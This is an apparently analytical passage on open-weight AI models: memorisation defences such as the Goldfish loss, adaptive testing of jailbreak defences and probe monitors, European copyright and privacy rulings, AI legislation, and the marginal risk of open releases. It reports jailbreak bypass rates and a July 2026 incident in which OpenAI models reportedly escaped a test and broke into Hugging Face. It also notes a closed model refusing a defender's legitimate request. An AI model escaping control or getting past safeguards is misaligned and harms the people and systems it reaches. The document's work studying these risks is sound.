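G is the set of tokens that count toward the loss, and |G| is their number. The omitted tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A fixed rule selects which tokens to omit based on the preceding text, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage recurs. If the selection were random each time, the model would eventually learn them all. When a model trained this way starts to recite a passage, it soon reaches a token it has to guess.

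Suppose training with the Goldfish loss omits 2% of tokens, and a model has memorised everything else perfectly but guesses each omitted token correctly half the time. A 500-token passage has about ten omissions, so the model would reproduce it exactly about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). A 50-token passage has about one, so the model would reproduce it exactly about half the time. On these assumptions, the Goldfish loss protects long passages much better than short ones.

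The developers of Apertus, a fully open model from a non-commercial public project in Switzerland, adopted the Goldfish loss. Their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), explains that safeguards added after pretraining are fragile, since researchers had recovered memorised text from ChatGPT and other finished chatbots.

To measure the effect of the Goldfish loss, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. The comparison in the Apertus report used Llama-type test models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, not Apertus itself. The loss greatly reduced word-for-word recall at all three sizes, although recall rose slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model for the texts that appeared most often in its training data.

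*Positional Fragility in LLMs* gives figures for models of the same sizes. The researchers prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book and compared the next 500 it generated with the original, using Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Any two English texts share some words in order, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the book leaked. Rouge-L is better evidence here than an exact-match test because it also counts near-copies. A model that got only the omitted 2% wrong would fail an exact-match test despite reproducing almost the whole passage.

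In these experiments, models protected by omitting 2% of tokens during training did about as well on benchmarks as ordinary ones. But in the 2024 paper, a model that skipped one token in four learned more slowly from the same amount of text. It caught up only after training on as many tokens as the ordinary model, not counting the skipped ones, which takes about a third more text.

### Testing by people who know the defence

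A defence may block every jailbreak in a published collection, but attackers can invent new ones. Security researchers therefore assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues applied this standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, including circuit breakers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

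The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks those papers used, but they were poor estimates of how well the defences would work against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

Releasing a defended model makes its defences much easier to test. Outsiders can inspect its weights, compare it with the undefended version and attack it as many times as they like without having an account banned. Simko and colleagues released their defended models for this kind of work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a difference they could not have detected from a low score on a cybersecurity test.

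Researchers can also run adaptive tests on their own defences. Snare fine-tunes a model so that automated searches for attack text tend to fail or to leave recognisable traces in the text they produce. Du and colleagues tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B with one search method, assuming the attacker knew about the traces, and the search never succeeded. This is better than testing only against old attacks, but the inventors of a defence may not think of the attack that would defeat it.

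Snare's headline success rate for attackers, 1%, excludes jailbreaks that left a trace. The rate including them was 8.27%. The lower figure is relevant only if the operator checks for traces and blocks requests that leave them. These checks mistakenly flagged 0.23% of harmless texts on average for two of the models and 4.95% for the third, Vicuna-13B.

Closed defences can have informed testers too, but the company chooses them. Anthropic had the British and American government AI institutes and FAR.AI test versions of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. The company had compared an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they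 have no copy of those classifiers.

### Whether the defences work on larger models

Many of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell. This doubt is strongest for defences that retrain the model. Circuit breakers gave very different results on two models of the same size, so their performance on one 50 times larger is hard to predict. Simko and colleagues saw similar benefits from honeypot training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that is a small step up from 8 billion. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of training Snare grows with model size and could be substantial for very large models.

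*Democratizing AI* (2025) provides better evidence that the Goldfish loss works at scale. It used the loss while continuing to train models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models reproduced the training texts about as rarely as control texts left out of this training. The rate rose slightly for the larger model, probably because it had already memorised some of the omitted tokens during pretraining. However, the experiment counted only exact matches, and it omitted half the tokens, so it doesn't establish that omitting 2% would be enough for a model with 405 billion parameters.

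Probes are the best-supported defence, because Google has deployed them commercially and other developers have tested them on large models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in conversations with an AI agent, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to read the text. The researchers set the detection threshold so that at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations would trigger an alarm.

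They also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replay can't show what attackers would have tried next if the probe had blocked them. Kramár and colleagues are more cautious about Google's probes, and say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

Experiments also differ from commercial products in more than model size. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and had to design new types of probe to handle them. A test that used only short prompts would have missed this problem, however large the model.

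## Use of the findings in copyright, privacy and AI safety law

Even if a filter stops a chatbot from reciting a book, a court may still have to decide whether the model's weights contain the book. The difference between memorisation and training-data extraction therefore matters legally as well as technically. Privacy authorities instead need to know how likely anyone is to recover information about a particular person. AI safety law depends less on any single finding, because it mostly regulates how developers test and protect their models.

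### Whether a model contains a copy of a work

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on the copyright question within a week of each other in November 2025, but they had very different evidence.

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The official text of the judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT a few plain questions about each song, without web search, and it answered with altered but recognisable versions of the lyrics.

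The court first considered whether the lyrics were in the models. It accepted from published research that models can memorise training text, citing among others the 2021 study of GPT-2, an open-weight model. It reasoned that if the training data is known, a long enough match in response to a simple prompt can prove memorisation. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. OpenAI argued that users can steer a chatbot into producing a text, and submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example supported GEMA, which had obtained the lyrics with much simpler prompts.

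The second issue was whether memorised lyrics legally count as copies. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work through it, directly or with technical help. LG München I held that model weights can meet this definition even though they contain only numbers that produce probabilities. It compared them to an MP3 file, which discards part of the original recording, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information. GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of data for each song, and the court did not have to decide how memorisation works inside the model.

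The evidence that the models had memorised substantial parts of the lyrics is strong. The evidence for the court's statement that training had transferred the lyrics into the parameters completely is weaker, because the models' answers contained changes. GEMA attributed the changes to random token selection. That is plausible, and anyone with the models' weights could test it by calculating the probability of the exact lyrics. The court also had no matched controls, such as songs released after the models' training. Controls would matter more in a dispute over short phrases than in one over whole verses.

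EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the owner has reserved the right. The court held that this exception covers copies made to assemble a training set but not copies that remain in the model, because those are not used for further analysis. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling interprets "reproduction" too broadly and undermines the purpose of the exception.

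The effort needed to extract a text from a model also affects who is liable for the output. LG München I held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple, but accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer. On this reasoning, a book that Gemini 2.5 Pro continued on request would be stronger evidence against the developer than one that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only after 258 jailbreak attempts. Either output could still be evidence that the model's weights contain a copy of the book.

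The court went further and said a copy can exist even if perceiving the work requires special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. This could matter for the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised but that nobody could realistically obtain by prompting. The court didn't have to decide such a case because ChatGPT readily produced the lyrics. It also stressed that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, which is hardly true of the passages from the novel.

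The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in their outputs. A filter could block the lyrics only in the outputs. OpenAI told the court that researchers have not yet found a way to make a model unlearn a particular text, so complying with the part of the order that covers the models could be much harder.

#### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, originally complained about both the model's training and its outputs. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It dropped the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

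The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", which the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits. Getty accepted that the model did not store its photographs, but argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have involved infringement. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this argument. She reasoned that an object can stop being an infringing copy once it no longer holds the work, but it must have held the work at some point, and on the agreed facts the weights never had.

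One expert pointed out that the LAION-5B training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times more than the 3.44 gigabytes of early versions of Stable Diffusion. The weights are therefore too small to contain every image, but they could still contain some. At the dataset's average file size, 3.44 gigabytes would hold about 78,000 of its five billion images. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion could produce nearly identical copies of some training images, probably because those images had appeared many times in the training data. But Getty neither claimed nor proved that the model had memorised any of Getty's photographs.

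The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. In Munich, the claimant had shown that the models could reproduce its works, while in London the claimant had conceded that the model contained none. An English claimant who proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph would raise an issue the High Court of Justice did not have to decide. The defendant could still cite the judgment in its favour, because it describes the weights as the product of learned patterns and features.

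The English judgment also treats open-weight and hosted models differently. The judge found that an infringing copy can be intangible and that downloading weights in the UK would count as importing them. Using Stability's hosted service would not, because the model stayed on servers abroad. If a higher court decided that such weights are infringing copies, a developer could be liable for releasing them but would not commit secondary infringement by offering the same model through a foreign website.

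#### The appeals

Neither ruling is final. The GEMA case is on appeal before the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, points to a related case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, which concerns Google's chatbot and press articles. An adviser to that court has suggested in a non-binding opinion that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

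Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that the term does not require anyone to have made an actual copy, and the judge's comment that the issue has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Mondaq reports that, because Getty withdrew the training claim, the judge had the court's order state that she had not ruled on it. The appeal is therefore unlikely to settle whether training a model in the UK on protected works is lawful.

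Claims about training need different evidence. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered a developer not to copy several songs to train a music-generating model, including in the United States. To prove such a claim, a rights holder needs to know what the developer copied. Memorised text can help show this, but a developer may have copied a work that its model didn't memorise.

### Why one model and one book do not decide another case

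Copyright claims concern particular works, whereas most research on memorisation reports averages. Cooper and colleagues measured individual books partly for this reason. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, so an average over the two would mislead a court about either author's claim.

Suppose a novelist sues OpenAI over a little-known novel. The *Harry Potter* result shows that a model can memorise a whole book, which contradicts any claim that models never store text, but it is very weak evidence that OpenAI's model memorised this novel. Showing that Llama had also memorised the novel would be better evidence, especially if OpenAI had trained on the same pirated collection. However, models of similar size often differ greatly in how much of the same book they memorise, so the novelist would still need evidence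 from OpenAI's model itself.

A court can order a developer to disclose evidence that researchers can't obtain on their own. An expert allowed to examine a closed model's weights could calculate the probability that the model generates each passage of a novel, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama. Open-weight models let researchers develop this method and find its errors before experts use it in court.

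Cooper and colleagues distinguish three issues in US copyright law: whether training was fair use, whether the model is itself a copy or a derivative work, and whether its outputs reproduce protected text. Their results bear on the second and third but not the first. They suggest that text encoded in the weights may count as a copy even if extracting it is impractical. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a model. Fair use could still protect the developer, but the analysis may differ for an open-weight model because its developer distributes any copies inside it instead of only using them internally.

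Differences in how much of each book a model memorises also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. If a model has memorised one author's novel and hardly anything of another's, the two may have different claims. The findings undermine one side's argument that models contain only general statistical patterns, and the other side's argument that they are giant copying machines.

Evidence of memorisation also doesn't prove economic harm. US courts may consider market substitution, where people use the copy instead of buying the original. Cooper warns that this is separate from both memorisation and training-data extraction. A cheap, readable copy of a whole novel could replace a sale, but thousands of disordered fragments that cost more to generate than the book costs to buy probably could not. Prospective plaintiffs want to cite the disputed figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which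 is concerning partly for this reason.

### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, so a developer has a strong interest in arguing that its finished model contains none. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. But in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case.

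Under the Opinion, the likelihood that someone recovers personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. The same applies to the likelihood that a user obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, a standard from recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and any other information that could help to identify a person.

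The EDPB set no numerical threshold, and a probability per query is not enough to apply its test. Suppose a chatbot reveals someone's address in one out of every million relevant answers. One person who asks 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the service gives ten million such answers, the address will appear about ten times on average. Whether the risk is insignificant therefore depends on the model, how many people can try, and how often.

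The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different tests for a model available to the public and one that only a company's employees can use. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no company can monitor attempts to recover data from them. Safeguards on a hosted model can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but they do not make the weights anonymous.

The Opinion suggests testing models against known attacks as evidence of anonymity. These attacks include membership inference and attempts to make a model reproduce its training data. The Opinion warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. ChatGPT, for instance, appeared to leak almost no training data until researchers tried a different attack.

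Tests designed for copyright are also poorly suited to privacy. They usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, but a name and telephone number are far shorter, and lowering the minimum would produce more false positives. For a telephone number, a researcher could compare the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to invented numbers in the same format. This comparison would still miss cases where a model reveals a correct fact in different words from the training text.

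The EDPB says authorities may conclude that a developer has failed in its duty of accountability under Article 5(2) of the GDPR if it can't document adequate measures to make a model anonymous. The developer therefore needs evidence about its own model. Leak rates measured in other developers' models, such as Pythia or Llama, would not be enough to show whether that model contains personal data.

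Later guidance has continued to focus on individual circumstances. In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advised developers to test whether people could recover personal data from their models and to document the results. It also accepted that, even if a model isn't anonymous, safeguards around it might make recovery through the complete system sufficiently unlikely. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Although the case wasn't about AI, it supports the idea that model weights may count as personal data for one holder but not another, depending on what else each knows.

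### What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

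Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. Under Recital 114, testing may be internal or independent, as appropriate, so outside evaluation is not always compulsory.

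The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. Independent evaluation is not required if, for example, the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Under the chapter, evaluators should have the access they need, which may include gradients, internal activity and a version of the model with few safeguards. Safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

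These commitments address a central weakness of research on surrogates. An evaluator with this access could check whether the closed model contains a mechanism discovered in an open one, instead of inferring that it does. However, the Code doesn't give every academic the same access, and companies can meet its commitments without publishing everything an evaluator finds.

The Code's copyright chapter commits developers to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. This applies whether they use the model in their own products or supply it to another company. The chapter doesn't set a maximum rate of reproduction or require any particular test for memorisation. A developer could try to comply by filtering outputs, but the Munich ruling suggests that the copy in the weights may itself be unlawful.

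#### How the rules treat open models

Under Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply some of the technical documentation. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an open-weight model doesn't qualify if, for example, its licence allows only research or non-commercial use.

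The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the copyright policy or the summary of training content. According to Recital 104, this is because an open-source release may reveal little about the data used to train the model or how the developer complied with copyright law. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid adversarial testing of such a model by publishing its weights.

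Some of the Code's commitments are harder to meet once a model is public, because a developer can't keep a filter attached to weights that other people run. For open-source models, the copyright chapter therefore lets developers warn users against infringement in the documentation instead of prohibiting it in the terms of use. The commitment to technical safeguards still applies, and training methods such as the Goldfish loss are more useful for meeting it than filters.

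The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that stealing an exempt model would give a thief little that isn't already available. However, the stolen weights could still contain personal data or copyrighted text. Since the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, a closed model could become exempt fairly soon after its release.

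Research on open models can help with most of these legal requirements, but it can't meet them alone:

| Requirement | What research on open models can supply | What must come from the developer's own model or records |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing (AI Act, Article 55) | Attack methods and reliable ways to score the answers | The model's resistance, with and without its system-level safeguards |
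| Independent evaluation (Code, safety chapter) | White-box methods and evaluators who have practised using them | Access to the model, and the results |
| Safeguards against infringing outputs (Code, copyright chapter) | Tests for memorisation and defences against it | How often the finished product reproduces protected text |
| Copyright policy and training summary (AI Act, Article 53) | Very little | What data the developer used and how it obtained it |
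| Evidence of anonymity (GDPR) | Known attacks and ways to calculate the chance of a leak | The chance of recovering personal data from this model |

Neither the Act nor the Code cites a study of jailbreaks or memorisation in open-weight models as the basis for these requirements. The research may have influenced the drafters, but the legal texts are not evidence that it did. The Munich court, by contrast, cited research on memorisation when it explained its findings.

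### Frontier-model laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It defines these developers by revenue and by the computing power used in training, so publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt them. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

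Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could use open models to check their tools before examining a company. If a method misses a weakness that researchers deliberately put into an open model, its failure to find weaknesses in a commercial model should be treated as weak evidence that there are none. But the audit concerns the company and its own systems, so testing only open models would not be enough.

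## Whether the research benefit justifies open release, and what could replace it

Most research on jailbreaks and memorised training data was possible only because developers had published model weights. Supporters of open release often give this as a reason to keep publishing them. They argue that research into AI's weaknesses matters, that much of it needs weights, that developers of closed models won't give outsiders equal access, and that the benefit of the research exceeds the harm added by open release.

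It is easy to accept that the research matters. Work on model extraction led OpenAI and Google to change their APIs, and the court in Munich relied on research into memorisation. But a decision about release concerns one new model, not open models in general. If Z.ai kept its next model closed, researchers would still have every Llama, Qwen and OLMo they had already downloaded. On this view, a release is justified if:

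B₁ − B₀ > H₁ − H₀

B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm if the developer releases the weights, and B₀ and H₀ are the benefit and harm if it doesn't. The right-hand side is the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. Supporters of release reasonably insist that critics subtract H₀, so they should also subtract B₀, the benefit of research that people could do anyway.

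Research is also only one of the benefits of open release. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), one of the builders of OLMo, lists commercial interests, fear of concentrated power and a belief in freedom as reasons for openness alongside scientific progress. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument (*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). These reasons might justify a release that research alone can't.

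### Would older or smaller models do?

The CSET study leaves little doubt that much of the research needs weights, but most of the models in its sample had 70 billion parameters or fewer and are now old. Similarly, Lambert's lecture lists open-weight models used for research from OPT in 2022 to Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The list omits Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although both appear in the lecture's timeline of key releases. This is one person's list, and models a few months old have had little time to appear in papers. Still, researchers seem to get a lot of use from models far behind the frontier.

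Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so many university groups couldn't afford to run it even though the download is free. The open models that add the most risk may therefore be the ones that the fewest academics can study.

Small models are good enough for checking a method. GPT-2 and Pythia were adequate for testing whether outsiders could measure a model's width, and Pythia was adequate for checking the formula for how often a memorised passage appears. Small models are much worse for learning how a large model behaves, including how much text it memorises. Testing the Goldfish loss at 405 billion parameters required a model of that size.

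Sometimes a new release also gives outsiders a kind of model they have never been able to examine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with enabling independent safety research on models near the frontier. R1 wrote out long chains of reasoning, which Llama 3 hadn't learned to do, so researchers studying that reasoning would have gained little from another year with Llama 3. A release like this is probably worth much more to science than one that only scores a few points higher on benchmarks.

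Developers could also delay releasing weights. A one-year delay would make open-weight models even more outdated as surrogates for current commercial systems, but it would only postpone most studies of how memorisation or refusal works.

### Estimating what a release adds

Two publications from 2024 did much to make marginal risk the usual standard in this debate. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues explained how to assess it. An analyst starts with a specific threat, then estimates how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

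Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In their own analysis, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Later evidence from Casper and colleagues supports the concern about images. They report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

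The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also judged open-weight models by their marginal risk in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. This supports open release only provisionally, and the models available in mid-2024 were far less capable than today's.

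A developer can estimate marginal risk before releasing a model's weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025. It made a deliberately dangerous version of the model and compared it with the closed o3 and with open-weight models that people could already download. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to its decision to release the model.

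The weakness of such comparisons is that each release can raise the baseline. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to attackers than the last. No single release would look alarming, but after ten the total increase would be 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A fixed limit avoids this problem. OpenAI's other comparison, with o3, came close to providing one because the company had rated o3 below its "High" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity.

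### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which made the cyber risk much harder to dismiss. Z.ai itself warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them.

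Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. They conclude that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help, and that its release significantly increases what malicious actors can do. They acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

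The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published an assessment twelve days earlier that sounds less alarming. Vonk gives figures from both:

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete successes, over 410 attempts |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
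| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. They count successes differently, and Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best American scores available. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models, which is consistent with the Chinese model roughly matching Anthropic's April model in August.

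Marginal risk is better judged by comparing a model with what attackers could already get. In another of Anthropic's tests, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, while its open-weight predecessor GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The successes were few, but they suggest a real increase in capability over older downloadable models.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulations, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. But two of the three techniques require control that Claude's API doesn't give its users, as Vonk explains. The result therefore mainly shows how much protection a developer gets from hosting its own model, more than how well the two companies trained their models to refuse.

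Vonk is also wary of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic doesn't release its own weights, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk adds that Anthropic didn't mention the two-week delay when it wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". But the delay seems to have had little lasting effect, since modified versions were online within days of the release.

It is less clear whether serious harm has followed. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents that would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed.

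A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in Firefox that could expose a user's files, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

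The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence because the count rises whether defenders or attackers find more flaws, and it doesn't show whether open or closed models helped find them. So far, there is good evidence that GLM-5.3 gave attackers new capabilities, but no reliable estimate of the harm they have done with them.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders rests partly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and OpenAI and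 Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban.

The incident is a good argument for giving defenders capable models without overly strict filters. It is a weaker argument for giving such models to everyone, because a company could instead let verified security teams use a less restricted closed model.

### A decision nobody can reverse

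OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after finding that it had made the model excessively flattering. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI discovered a serious problem with that model, it could stop offering the file but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

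This makes information before a release especially valuable. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of net good and a 10% chance of doing 60 units of net harm. The expected value of releasing it now is positive:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

But suppose the developer could learn which kind of model it is from a few months of limited access, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units. The developer would then release only the good one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Waiting would be better than releasing immediately, even though releasing immediately would be better than never releasing. If the developer learned nothing from the trial, however, the delay would reduce the expected value from 3 to 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the value of staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible, depends on what the developer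 learns at each stage.

Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers from Waterloo, FAR.AI and elsewhere could bypass the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, still calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" and says closed models may have similar weaknesses. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened closed models through fine-tuning services, which gives her second claim some support. The developer of a closed model can at least monitor or withdraw such a service.

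Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better than teaching a model to refuse. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, in one case using less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, didn't work. Filtering may be especially difficult in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

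A filtered model could be a good compromise. Someone studying refusal or memorised novels doesn't usually need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. A filtered model would be less suitable for studying whether a jailbreak produces dangerously useful answers, which is what governments most want to know.

Critics also point out that attackers can use surrogates. Researchers used Vicuna, which anyone could download, to develop the 2023 attacks on ChatGPT. The more closely an open model resembles a commercial one, the more useful it is to both researchers and attackers. But researchers report the vulnerabilities they find, which gives companies a chance to fix them. Since many surrogates are already available, one more probably adds little to this risk, unless it is closely related to a commercial model that previously had no such surrogate.

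### What could replace open weights

The claim that closed developers won't grant equal access is mostly true, but researchers don't always need equal access. They need enough for a particular study. The main alternatives differ in what they provide and who can take it away:

| Substitute | What it allows | Who controls it | What it can't replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Approved researchers study a closed model in depth, sometimes with its safeguards off | The developer | Research without permission, and replication by anyone who doubts the result |
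| Research API | Remote experiments that return more than the public API does, such as some internal activity | The developer | Unlimited retraining, or access to the same version for years |
| Government testing | Officials test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, including with information too sensitive to publish | The government, with the developer's cooperation if the model is closed | A large, independent research community choosing its own questions |
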